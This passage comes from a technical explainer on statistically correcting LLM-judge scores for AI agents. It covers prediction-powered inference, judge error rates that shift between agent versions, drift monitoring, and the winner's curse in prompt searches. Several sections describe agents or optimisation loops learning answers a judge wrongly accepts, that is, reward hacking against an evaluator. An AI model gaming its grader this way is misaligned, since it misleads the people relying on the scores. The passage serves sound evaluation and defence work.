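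|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's acceptance rate on 5,000 answers | none | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Accuracy, from 500 labels | 4.8 | none | none |
| Judge gap, from 500 labels | none | 2.6 | none |
| False-accept rate, from 300 wrong answers | none | none | 2.8 |
| False-reject rate, from 200 correct answers | none | none | 0.9 |
| Total variance | 4.8 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
| Standard error | 2.2 points | 1.8 points | 2.1 points |

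About five-sixths of PPI's variance comes from estimating the judge gap from only 500 labels. If the judge marked an unlimited number of answers, PPI's standard error would fall only from 1.76 to 1.61 points. Adding 500 labels instead would lower it to 1.34. For Rogan–Gladen, the 5,000 judge marks improve precision only about as much as 25 extra labels would.

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) shows the same limit in an estimate of how many of the top four results in a shopping search were relevant. With human labels for 30 queries, the standard error was 4.45. Adding judgments by Claude 3 Sonnet on 60,000 more queries lowered it to 3.50, at a cost of $946. Halving a standard error usually takes four times as many labelled queries, so by the same rule the judgments helped about as much as human labels for 18 more queries.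 Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, lowered the standard error from 4.45 to 3.86 for $79, about as much as 10 more labelled queries would.

Most of that judging was unnecessary, since Divekar found that 3,000 judged queries gave nearly the same standard error as 60,000. The gains had therefore levelled off by about 100 judged queries per labelled one. In theory, tuned PPI already achieves about 91% of the possible reduction in variance with 10 judged answers per label, the ratio in the invented case.

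The standard error of a corrected score should include the uncertainty in the judge gap as well as in the judge's average. In the invented case, leaving out the gap's uncertainty would give a standard error of 0.7 points instead of 1.8. Arawjo gives an example of what can go wrong, using 860 real student essays on four topics. Six LLM judges scored each essay, and their average scores differed between topics (*p* = 0.0002), even though trained human raters had found no significant difference (*p* = 0.47). A correction based on 30 human labels per topic hardly shrank the apparent difference, but it revealed enough uncertainty that the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.31).

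### Tuning the weight

In the audit, 190 of the 250 answers that the judge accepted were correct (76%), as were 10 of the 250 that it rejected (4%). The testers can therefore count each accepted answer as 0.76 of a correct answer and each rejected one as 0.04. Averaging these values over all 5,500 answers gives 42.6%, which is the tuned PPI estimate.

Each additional accepted answer adds 0.76 − 0.04 = 0.72 to the estimated number of correct answers. Multiplying 0.72 by 5,000/5,500, the share of answers without labels, gives the weight of 0.65. With *n* labelled and *N* unlabelled answers, the general formula for the weight is

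weight = covariance of judge and oracle / ((1 + *n*/*N*) × variance of judge).

The weight is near 0 if the judge's marks barely predict correctness, and near 1 if the judge is almost perfect and there are many more marks than labels. Researchers call this method PPI++.

Tuning matters most when the agent is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time, and the judge still accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 5% of correct ones. With 500 labels and 5,000 judge marks, the estimate would have a standard error of 0.97 points using the labels alone and 1.13 using ordinary PPI. Adding the judge's marks makes the estimate worse because the judge's errors vary more from answer to answer than the agent's correctness does. Tuned PPI would lower the weight on the judge's marks to about 0.41, giving a standard error of 0.81.

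How much tuned PPI gains depends on ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's marks and the oracle's. Arawjo gives a formula for the number of labels that would be equally precise without a judge. In the notation used here, it is

equivalent labels = *n* / (1 − ρ² × *N*/(*N* + *n*)).

In the invented audit, ρ² is 0.54, which gives the 980 labels in the earlier table. If the judge's error rates stayed the same, ρ² would be 0.33 for the agent that is right 95% of the time and 0.25 for one that is right 10% of the time. So a judge can become less useful for estimating accuracy even when its *J* stays the same.

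### How the methods compare in simulations and real data

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, January 2026) compares these methods in theory, in simulations and on real data. It proves that with large samples, PPI's variance is never higher than Rogan–Gladen's if both use the same random audit and the judge is better than chance. The variances are equal only if the judge is perfect. It also proves that for accept/reject marks, tuned PPI has the lowest variance any standard method can achieve without further assumptions.

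Their simulations each used 2,000 answers, with an average of 20, 100 or 200 labels. The judges' *J* ranged from 0.2 to 0.6, and the agent's accuracy from 10% to 90%. Intervals based on the judge's uncorrected average often missed the true accuracy by a wide margin. The intervals from all the correction methods contained it about as often as they should, but their widths differed greatly. When the judge had equal error rates for correct and wrong answers, tuned PPI's intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than ordinary PPI's. At a *J* of 0.2, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as tuned PPI's.

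The simulated judges had the constant error rates that Rogan–Gladen assumes, but it still did badly because it divides by *J*. When *J* is 0.2, a 1-point error in the judge's acceptance rate becomes a 5-point error in the estimate. The problem is much smaller for a better judge. In the invented case, where *J* is 0.75, Rogan–Gladen's interval is only about 37% wider than tuned PPI's. The simulations always drew the labels at random, so they didn't test the case where Rogan–Gladen has an advantage, which is when the share of correct answers differs between the audit and the new data.

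For the test on real data, Chen and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' responses. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated 10% of the votes as labels, which left 41 to 49 per comparison, and repeated the analysis with 1,000 random selections. The 90% intervals had these average widths:

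| Method | Average width of interval |
|---|---|
| Tuned PPI | 27 to 30 points |
| PPI | 35 to 44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points |

An interval 76 points wide is almost useless, but even tuned PPI may have gained little here over using the votes alone. By the usual formula, 41 to 49 votes would give a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points wide without the judge. The judges' *J* was only 0.14 to 0.46 in one sample, so their marks added little information. The results are good evidence against using Rogan–Gladen with a weak judge, but they don't show that adding a weak judge's marks gives a better estimate than the votes alone.

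*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* cites a 2003 epidemiological analysis by Greiner, which showed that the Rogan–Gladen correction can increase an estimate's average squared error. This can happen when the correction removes a small bias but adds a lot of random error.

### When labels are very few

Tuned PPI is guaranteed to be at least as precise as the labels alone, but only for large samples. The testers estimate the weight from the same labels it will adjust, and with 15 to 50 labels that estimate can be far off. As Arawjo explains, PPI++ can then do worse than the labels alone, and its intervals can be too narrow because they are calculated as if the weight were known.

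*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact condition under which PPI++ helps, for a version that splits the labels so that it doesn't tune the weight on the same labels it adjusts. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the correlation between the judge and the oracle must be at least 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of labels. The minimum is 0.28 for 15 labels, 0.19 for 30 and 0.04 for 500. These figures are only a rough guide for accept/reject marks, which don't follow a normal distribution, and they are the minimum for any gain, however small.

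Arawjo's simulations suggest that the correlation must be higher for the gain to justify the effort. When ρ² was 0.4, a correlation of about 0.63, adding the judge's scores was equivalent to having about 1.57 times as many labels on average, and at least 1.36 times as many. When ρ² was 0.2, the gain was only 6% in the worst case. Arawjo therefore recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. Even at 0.4, adding 300 judge scores to 30 labels is equivalent to adding only about 17 labels.

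To make the weight more stable, Arawjo's software package, evalstats, combines two numbers. One is the usual estimated weight. The other, τ, shows how consistently the labels support relying on the judge. The program resamples the labelled answers 800 times, estimates the weight each time, and sets τ to the share of resamples in which it is at least 0.5. The final weight is

*w* × estimated weight + (1 − *w*) × τ, where *w* = *n*/(*n* + 20).

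With 30 labels, *w* is 0.6. If the estimated weight is 0.65 and 90% of the resamples give at least 0.5, the final weight is 0.75. With 500 labels, *w* is 0.96, so the adjustment has little effect. The program also widens the interval to allow for uncertainty in the weight.

Arawjo first tried moving the weight towards a fixed value. Moving it towards 1 gave worse results than the labels alone when the judge was poor, and moving it towards 0 lost much of the benefit of a good judge. The combined method avoids most of both losses, but with a very accurate judge it can be slightly less likely than ordinary PPI++ to detect a real difference.

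In simulations of 2,046 situations with no true difference between two groups, an ordinary *t*-test on uncorrected judge scores found a false difference 15.3% of the time on average. The corrected test did so 4.7% of the time, close to the intended 5%. On real judge data, chosen to be especially difficult, the rates were 57.1% and 5.9%. The simulations used only numerical scores, while one of the four real datasets had binary scores.

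The correction was less reliable when the simulated testers didn't choose the labelled items at random. The corrected test's average rate of false differences rose only to 6.3%, but in the worst case it was 21%. People who label whichever answers look suspicious would also break the assumption of random selection. For numerical scores, evalstats therefore compares the judge's average on the labelled items with its average on the unlabelled ones. If the averages differ by more than chance would explain, it moves the weight towards 1 to rely less on the labelled sample. The same comparison is a useful warning for accept/reject marks, but similar averages don't prove that the labelled items were chosen at random.

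A correction can still fail to detect a real improvement. In Arawjo's synthetic example of feedback on practice interviews, the judge's preference for length hid a true improvement of 1.5 points. With 15 labels per version, the corrected difference was 1.43 points (interval 0.53 to 2.32). Over 60 repetitions, the corrected estimate was close to the true improvement on average, but the correction changed the verdict in only about 63% of them.

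Perfect agreement in a small audit causes another problem. If the judge and the oracle agree on all 30 labels, PPI estimates the gap as exactly zero, with no uncertainty, even though the judge may make errors outside the sample. Arawjo suggests adding two made-up cases to the labels, one false accept and one false reject. Their effects on the estimated gap cancel out, but they widen the interval. Reports that use this adjustment should disclose it.

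### Correcting an average does not correct the marks

Rogan–Gladen and PPI correct the average score but don't identify which of the judge's marks are wrong. In the invented case, the judge accepted 2,700 of the 5,000 new answers and the PPI estimate is that only 2,200 are correct, but the individual marks don't change. Tuned PPI assigns 0.76 to every accepted answer and 0.04 to every rejected one, so if the judge accepts both Malfunkshun and Mother Love Bone for the same question, both count as 0.76. Correcting the rewards for individual answers with an audit requires a different method.

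A judge can make finer distinctions with numerical scores. Rogan–Gladen has no direct equivalent for such scores, but PPI still subtracts the average difference between the judge and the oracle. Chen and colleagues found that learning from the audit what each score means can be more precise. Judge A in the earlier example gave every correct answer 0.9 and every wrong answer 0.7, so the testers could replace 0.9 with 1 and 0.7 with 0. Ordinary PPI would correct the average but leave the scores only 0.2 apart, so it would use much less of the information in them.

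### Choosing an estimate

The choice of correction depends mainly on how the testers sampled the items for the audit, and then on how many labels they have and how well the judge agrees with the oracle.

| Situation | Estimate to report |
|---|---|
| Random audit, at least 50 labels, ρ² above 0.2 | tuned PPI |
| Random audit, 15 to 50 labels, ρ² above 0.2 | tuned PPI with a stabilised weight, next to the result from the labels alone |
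| Random audit, but fewer than 15 labels or ρ² below 0.2 | labels alone |
| Audit with a different share of correct answers, and good evidence that the error rates are stable | Rogan–Gladen, if *J* is high |
| Audit from a different population, and no such evidence | none until the testers have labelled a random sample of the new answers |

If the testers drew the 500 invented audit answers at random from the same population as the other 5,000, they should report 42.6%, with an interval of 39.6% to 45.7%. If the 5,000 questions came from an easier set and a new audit was impossible, they could report the Rogan–Gladen estimate of 45.3%, but they would have to state that it assumes the judge's error rates did not change.

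## Checking that the correction holds for a changed agent

Suppose the developers of the invented HotpotQA agent change its prompt, and the judge's acceptance rate rises from 50% to 59%. The agent still answers 40% of questions correctly, and the judge still rejects 5% of its correct answers. But its wrong answers are more convincing, so the judge accepts 35% of them instead of 20%.

| | Old agent | New agent |
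|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| False-reject rate | 5% | 5% |
| False-accept rate | 20% | 35% |
| Judge's acceptance rate | 50% | 59% |
| Rogan–Gladen estimate with the old agent's error rates | 40% | 52% |
| Rogan–Gladen estimate with each agent's own error rates | 40% | 40% |

With the old error rates, the correction gives (0.59 − 0.20)/0.75, or 52%, which turns a false gain of 9 points into one of 12. The 9 points arise because the judge accepts an extra 15% of the wrong answers, which are 60% of all answers. The correction divides these points by the old *J* of 0.75, as if they were a real improvement that the judge's errors had shrunk. PPI with the old judge gap would subtract 10 points from both scores and leave the false gain at 9.

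*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* gives the general formula. Let *x* be the new agent's true accuracy, and let δ be the change in the acceptance rate that comes only from changed error rates:

δ = (rise in false-accept rate) × (1 − *x*) − (rise in false-reject rate) × *x*.

The uncorrected comparison is wrong by δ − (1 − *J*) × (true difference), where *J* is the old agent's value. Correcting with the old error rates removes the second term, the usual shrinking of real differences, but changes the first term from δ to δ/*J*.

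The old rates can therefore still help when the true difference is large and δ is small. If the agent had improved from 40% to 60% and its false-accept rate had risen only to 22%, the uncorrected scores would understate the gain by 4.2 points, and the corrected ones would overstate it by 1.1. Between two similar agents there is little shrinking to remove, so the correction mostly enlarges δ. The corrected scores can also show a gain when accuracy has fallen. If the new agent's accuracy had dropped from 40% to 35% and its false-accept rate had risen to 35%, its corrected score would be 48%, an apparent gain of 8 points.

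### Three reasons the old rates may not fit

The new agent may differ from the old one only in how often it is right. In that case, Rogan–Gladen still works but PPI with the old judge gap does not, as in the earlier example with easier questions.

The changed agent may also get different questions wrong. Suppose the judge accepts 40% of wrong answers to comparison questions but only 10% of wrong answers to other questions. The judge's average false-accept rate then depends on what share of the agent's wrong answers are to comparison questions. The table shows two invented examples of how that average could rise from 20% to 35%.

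| Wrong answers accepted | Old agent | New agent with more errors on comparison questions | New agent with more persuasive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison questions | 40 of 100 (40%) | 100 of 250 (40%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |
| Other questions | 20 of 200 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | 50 of 200 (25%) |
| All questions | 60 of 300 (20%) | 105 of 300 (35%) | 105 of 300 (35%) |

In the middle column, the judge's error rates for each kind of question are the same as before. Its error is still class-conditional within each kind, so the testers can reuse the old labels by applying Rogan–Gladen to each kind separately and averaging the results. In the last column, the judge accepts more wrong answers to the same kinds of question. Its error is no longer class-conditional even within each kind, and the testers can't tell from the old labels how far the error rates have moved.

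To tell the two cases apart, the testers can give both agents the same questions and look at those that both got wrong. Suppose that, on these questions, the judge accepted only the new agent's answer 40 times and only the old agent's answer 10 times. The testers can compare these counts with McNemar's test. If the agents' errors were equally persuasive, each of these 50 questions would be equally likely to favor either agent, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 audits. To look for a change in false rejects, the testers can run the same test on the questions that both agents got right. A different mix of questions can't explain either result, because both agents answered the same ones.

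With many agents, the testers can instead shuffle the agents' names among answers to the same question, keeping right and wrong answers separate. If the judge's acceptance rates vary more between agents with the real names than with the shuffled ones, its errors depend on the agent. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* simulated agents that differed only in which tasks they failed, and the test gave a false positive about 5% of the time, as intended.

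### How often old rates failed in practice

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, a September 2026 study, tested old-version correction on agents whose true results were known. Its main data are 35 public submissions from mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent that people have run with many models. Each submission tried to fix the same 250 software issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and a patch counted as working if it passed the software's own tests. Three judges (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol) were given the issue and the patch, but not the test results or the agent's name. A fourth, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding after 87% of the patches, so the main results exclude it. The author chose 20 pairs of older and newer versions before seeing any verdicts, which gives 60 comparisons across the three judges.

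The judges accepted 40% to 66% of the median agent's failed patches, but the rate for individual agents ranged from 2% to 95%. They accepted a larger share of failed patches from stronger agents. After allowing for which issues each agent failed, the correlation between its success rate and its false-accept rate averaged 0.82, and *J* was lower for stronger agents. To split each comparison's error into two parts, the study predicted the judge's marks on each agent's patches from its marks on other agents' patches for the same issue with the same test result. Differences in which issues the agents solved, together with the usual shrinking, accounted for an average of 3.5 points of error, and errors specific to the agent accounted for 6.4. The two parts often had opposite signs and partly cancelled.

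The study repeated the analysis on two other datasets. AgentRewardBench has 1,106 expert-labelled runs by four web agents. τ-bench has customer-service conversations by two agents, scored by whether the database ends in the correct state.

| Dataset | Average error without correction | Average error with the other agent's rates | Comparisons made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.8 points | 19.5 points | 59 of 60 |
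| AgentRewardBench | 4.3 points | 6.7 points | 58% of 180 |
| τ-bench, airline | about 7 points | 28 points | 8 of 8 |
| τ-bench, retail | about 11 points | 46 points | 8 of 8 |

The SWE-bench result is partly due to weak judges. Their median *J* was 0.19 to 0.38, so the correction multiplied errors by roughly three to five, including the random error in the measured rates. The study estimated how much of the added error was random by simulating judges whose errors didn't depend on the agent. Correction increased the average error by a factor of about 1.7 for the simulated judges, compared with 5.2 for the real ones. On the patches that Claude Opus 5.5 did judge, correction raised its average error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points. For a judge with a *J* of 0.75, like the invented one, correction multiplies δ by only 1.33.

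The uncorrected scores did less harm. In 8 of the 60 comparisons, a judge's scores showed a significant improvement that the tests did not, and in 3 they missed one that the tests detected. No judge's scores showed a significant improvement for a version that was significantly worse. But the scores could still make a null result look like progress. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was run with a newer version of the agent and a higher effort setting, its success rate fell by 0.4 points, while GPT-6 Sol's scores showed a gain of 9.6 points.

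τ-bench did produce a confident reversal. GPT-4o was truly 9.0 points worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the retail tasks, but GPT-6 Sol scored it 17.8 points better. Claude often wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same turn, which the written policy forbids and the database check ignores. GPT-6 Sol cited this rule in nearly a third of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations and in none of its rejections of GPT-4o's. A HotpotQA judge that penalises unsupported side remarks could likewise reverse a comparison if one agent explains its answers and the other doesn't.

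A follow-up with eight configurations of another coding agent, OpenHands, again found that the judges accepted more of the stronger configurations' failures. It used the same 250 issues, so it doesn't show that the pattern extends to other tasks. The software tests can also be wrong. A separate model that saw the official fix disputed the test results for 23% of the sampled failures that most judges had accepted. The rate was about the same for strong and weak agents, so faulty tests probably don't explain the pattern. No person has checked these labels, and the code and the judges' individual marks are private.

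Other evidence shows judges favouring weaker models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each judge's own answers as the answer key and found that this inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because those models often made the same mistakes as the judge. A better HotpotQA agent might make fewer of the judge's mistakes, or it might make more plausible ones. Developers can't assume that either effect will be larger.

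### The same failure on exam questions

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* tested applying the same judge error rates to different models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The judges read a model's reasoning with its final answer removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. The paper measured the judges' error rates on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and used them to correct the scores of both Qwen and Gemma 3 12B.

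On the biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. With Mistral Large as judge, the uncorrected scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19.4 to 49.3. The judge's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, mainly because it rejected far more of Gemma's correct reasoning. Tuned PPI with separate labels for both models correctly put Gemma ahead, but with such a weak judge it still overestimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval also missed the true value.

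A quick check of *J* is not enough, as the mathematics questions show. The two models' values of *J* did not differ significantly there, yet the shared correction put Gemma significantly behind, by 8.9 points, when it was actually 0.3 points ahead. A small difference in error rates can matter a great deal when two models are almost equally accurate.

### A randomised test of the agent's final message

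One possible reason for agent-specific errors is that some agents describe their work more convincingly. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* tested this with 21 agents and 100 issues. Each judge marked every patch three times, once on its own, once with the agent's final message about that patch, and once with a message the same agent had written about a different issue. The mismatched message shows whether added text affects the judge even when it doesn't describe the patch.

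The agent's message had almost no average effect on false accepts:

| Judge | Change in false-accept rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −1.5 points | −4.2 to +1.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.5 points | −2.8 to +1.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | +0.6 points | −1.8 to +3.5 |

The unrelated messages made no clear difference either. These intervals make a large average increase unlikely, but messages from particular agents could still have an effect. The judges in the main experiment saw only patches, so these messages can't have caused its large differences between agents.

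The result seems to conflict with Elasky and colleagues' finding that a judge accepted more wrong solutions when the author defended them. But in that study the solution's author argued for it, while these agents only reported what they had done, and the judge could also check the patch itself. A short HotpotQA answer gives a reference-free judge much less to check, so the agent's explanation could influence the judge more.

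### Evidence from simulations

In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (November 2026), Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee derive the same δ/*J* error from a different starting point. They assume that the judge's errors depend on whether a run succeeded and on its visible features, such as length or number of tool calls, but not otherwise on the agent. The judge can then have different error rates on two agents because they produce different kinds of run. In principle, a tester who knew the relevant features could apply the correction to each kind of run separately, as in the example with comparison questions.

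In their simulations, they divided runs into 48 kinds and corrected a kind separately only if it had at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 600 labels from earlier runs, only 21% of a new agent's runs belonged to kinds with enough labels, and the average error was 18.8 points. With 4,800 labels, coverage rose to 80% and the error fell to 7.7 points. Labelling a random 12% of the new agent's own runs reduced the error to about 2 points.

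In a second simulation with four agents, the correction used one pair of error rates for all of them, and its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 1.6% of the time. It never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. Random audits of each agent's own runs kept the average bias below 0.3 points, and their intervals contained the true accuracy about 94% to 95% of the time. The authors deliberately made the judge's errors vary between kinds of run in these simulations, so the results show how badly a shared correction can fail but don't estimate how often that happens.

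The paper also reports figures for real agents from an earlier AgentRewardBench analysis that Ameur and colleagues did not rerun. In that analysis, three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Error rates measured on the other agents produced estimates between 9.7 points too high and 18.6 points too low. These figures fit the theory but don't show that length caused the errors, because longer runs may also differ in other ways.

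Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict doesn't solve the problem. If the judge accepts a certain kind of wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote over three independent verdicts will accept it about 65% of the time.

### Which changes need new labels

The testers need fresh labels whenever a change could affect the answers in ways that the old audit didn't cover. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends repeating the measurement when the domain, the marking rules, the response format or the model generation changes. For a HotpotQA agent, this gives the following rules:

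| What changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| Only the sample of questions, drawn from the same source | keep the old correction |
| The judge's model, prompt or threshold | have the new judge mark the old labelled answers; no new labels needed |
| The kinds of question | correct each kind separately if each has enough labels; otherwise label a random sample |
| The agent's model, prompt, tools or output format | label a random sample of the new agent's answers |
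| The definition of a correct answer | relabel the old answers under the new definition |

Collecting new labels is especially important when the agent has been trained on the judge's marks, because that training can teach the agent to produce answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

To compare two versions, the best approach is to choose questions at random, label both agents' answers to each, and estimate the difference directly with tuned PPI. This doesn't require the judge's error rates to be the same for both. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, the testers need about

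7.85 × (*d* − Δ²) × (1 − ρ²)/Δ² questions,

where *d* is the share of questions on which only one agent is right, and ρ is the correlation between the judged and true differences on individual questions. The table takes *d* as 25%. For the last column, it takes ρ as 0.46, the median on AgentRewardBench.

| True difference | Questions needed without a judge | Questions needed with a judge |
|---|---|---|
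| 10 points | 189 | 149 |
| 5 points | 778 | 613 |
| 3 points | 2,173 | 1,713 |

The judge reduces the number of labels needed by about a fifth here, but it would save less than 5% on SWE-bench, where ρ was about 0.21. Judges help less with comparisons than with single scores because two versions of an agent usually succeed and fail on the same questions, and only the questions where their results differ show which is better. Very small audits also give unreliable intervals. With 20 labelled tasks from AgentRewardBench, the 95% intervals contained the true difference only about 90% of the time, so *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* suggests a rough minimum of 40 labelled tasks.

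A check that finds no significant change in the judge's error rates doesn't justify saving labels by reusing the old rates to compare two similar agents, because it can miss a small change. In the invented case, the old audit has 300 wrong answers. Labelling roughly 163 of the new agent's answers, about 98 of them wrong, would give an 80% chance of detecting the rise in error rate from 20% to 35%. But no number of new labels would give the same chance of detecting a rise to 25%, because the old rate is too uncertain.

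### Monitoring without constant false alarms

A developer who often releases new versions will want to repeat these checks, but an ordinary significance test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated runs in which nothing had changed and found that repeating such a test after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. An alternative called an e-process raised one in about 3% of runs.

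An e-process works like a series of fair bets against the claim that nothing has changed. To monitor the invented judge's false-accept rate, the testers start with a score of 1. After labeling each new wrong answer, they multiply the score by 1.8 if the judge accepted the answer and by 0.8 if it didn't. If the rate is still 20%, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so the score doesn't grow on average. Its chance of ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the testers check. If the rate has risen to 35%, the score usually reaches 20 after about 50 wrong answers. This test assumes the old rate was exactly 20%. Testing against 25%, the upper end of the old audit's interval, is safer but takes about 120 wrong answers.

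Li's method monitors the judge by having it repeatedly mark a fixed set of human-labelled answers, called anchors. Since the answers and labels never change, any lasting shift in the marks must come from the judge. Li tested this by replacing one Gemini model with another as the judge. With 200 anchors, and one re-marked for every five new items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on the other. With 50 anchors, and one re-marked for every 20 new items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Anchors can't reveal that a new agent's mistakes are more persuasive, because they include none of its answers, so the testers also need a random sample of current answers.

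Repeated looks cause the same problem for estimates of accuracy. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, testers recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after each of 3,000 runs, and only 53.5% of the trials had the true accuracy inside every interval. With a confidence sequence, which uses wider intervals designed for repeated looks, 99.5% did. A confidence sequence is valid only while the agent stays the same, so the testers must start a new one whenever they update the agent.

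*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a company's routine for these checks. Each week, the company samples about 300 explanations from those the judge passed, sent for revision or dropped, giving extra weight to newer catalogue items. At least three people review each explanation. If the judge's agreement with the reviewers falls too far, the company retunes it and checks the new version by hand before using it. A HotpotQA team could use the same schedule, but it would have to reweight the answers to correct for the uneven sampling when estimating the judge gap. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises storing the judge's version and threshold with every sample so that the team can trace a change in the error rates to its cause.

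## How judge errors mislead an evolutionary search

An evolutionary search may make hundreds of changes with nobody checking the results in between, whereas a developer who changes an agent once can audit the new version before trusting its score. The search keeps the best candidate so far, called the incumbent, which may be a prompt, a program or a whole agent. A language model reads the incumbent, often with some of its failures, and writes a changed version. The search scores that version on a set of questions, replaces the incumbent with it if it scores higher, and repeats. GEPA, which searches over prompts, and AlphaEvolve, which searches over programs, work roughly this way.

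Noise or bias in the score can mislead the search. Noise is the luck of which questions a candidate gets. Bias here means that the judge grades one candidate more leniently than another.

### Noise and bias

Suppose a search produces 20 versions of a HotpotQA agent, each with a true accuracy of 40%. (All the numbers in this example and the next are invented.) The search scores each version by exact match on its own 50 questions. Each score has a standard error of 6.9 points, and the highest of 20 such scores is on average 1.87 standard errors too high, so the top-scoring version will appear about 53% accurate on average. This happens even if exact match makes no grading errors. With 500 questions per version, the highest score would average about 44%, and with 5,000 about 41%.

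Suppose a judge compares two candidates, A and B. It rejects 5% of each candidate's correct answers, but accepts 20% of A's wrong answers and 35% of B's.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 42% | 40% |
| False-accept rate | 20% | 35% |
| Correct and accepted, share of all answers | 39.9% | 38.0% |
| Wrong but accepted, share of all answers | 11.6% | 21.0% |
| Judge's acceptance rate | 51.5% | 59.0% |

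B scores 7.5 points higher than A although it is less accurate. It would have tied even with a false-accept rate of 22.5%. A candidate with A's error rates would have to be 52% accurate to match B's score. B scores higher because of the fourth row, the false-accept rate times the share of wrong answers. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) uses the same product as a risk score to rank settings by how vulnerable they are to reward hacking before any optimisation starts.

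More questions reduce noise but not bias. The next table shows how often each scorer would score A, the better candidate, above B if they answered separate random questions.

| Questions per candidate | Exact match prefers A | Judge prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58% | 22% |
| 500 | 74% | 1% |
| 5,000 | 98% | less than 0.1% |

With 50 questions, the better candidate, A, sometimes wins by luck because the judge's noise outweighs its bias, but with 500 questions the search almost always picks the worse candidate.

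Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. Error rates that were equal across candidates, with a *J* of 0.75, would also preserve the ranking, but they would shrink A's 2-point lead to 1.5 points. The search would then need about 1.8 times as many questions to detect that lead as reliably as with exact match.

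Trying more candidates can make both problems worse, because the search has more chances to get a lucky score and more chances to find a feature the judge wrongly rewards. If one candidate in 50 has such a feature, a search that tries 20 candidates will find at least one of them about a third of the time, and a search that tries 200 will find one 98% of the time.

### The winner's curse in prompt searches

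Statisticians call the inflated score of a selected candidate the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, work out its size when candidates differ in true quality. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the candidates' true accuracies and *e* the standard error of each score, leaving out any error that all the candidates share. If both follow normal distributions, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is, on average,

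*s*²/(*s*² + *e*²).

In the invented search, *s* was zero, so the winner's whole lead was luck. If the 20 versions had true accuracies that varied with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner would do better, but its score would still be misleading:

| Questions per version | Winner's apparent lead over the average | Real lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14.1 points | 2.2 points |
| 500 | 6.9 points | 4.5 points |
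| 5,000 | 5.7 points | 5.5 points |

Noise therefore also makes the search choose worse candidates, as well as overstating how good they are.

The problem grows when most proposed changes are harmful, because a harmful change passes only when measurement error happens to favor it. A change that makes the agent worse by one standard error of the comparison will still look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases its measured effect is too high by an average of 1.53 standard errors.

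Hu and Tang found that harmful changes were common. They had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages (Banking77) and solving school arithmetic problems (GSM8K). In each generation, the model was given its current instruction and four of its failures, and wrote four new versions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the current instruction, depending on the setting.

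Hu and Tang fixed the hypotheses for their main test in advance. In each of four settings, they ran eight searches for every combination of acceptance rule and number of selection questions that they tested. The results here are for searches that kept whatever scored better. The searches reused the same selection questions in every generation, as most systems do, and Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on a separate set of 600 questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than true accuracy with 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256. On Banking77, the score in searches with 16 questions rose by an average of 12.5 points, but true accuracy ended 0.6 points below that of the starting instruction.

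The same thing happened with GEPA, which returns the prompt that scores best on a validation set. With 16 validation questions, Hu and Tang measured these gains over the starting prompt:

| Task | Gain on the validation questions | Gain on 600 separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Banking77 | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| GSM8K | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |

With 256 validation questions, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. GEPA's developers report results on separate test sets, so this doesn't cast doubt on their published gains, but a user who treats the validation score as a measure of progress may be badly wrong. In Hu and Tang's own searches, scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

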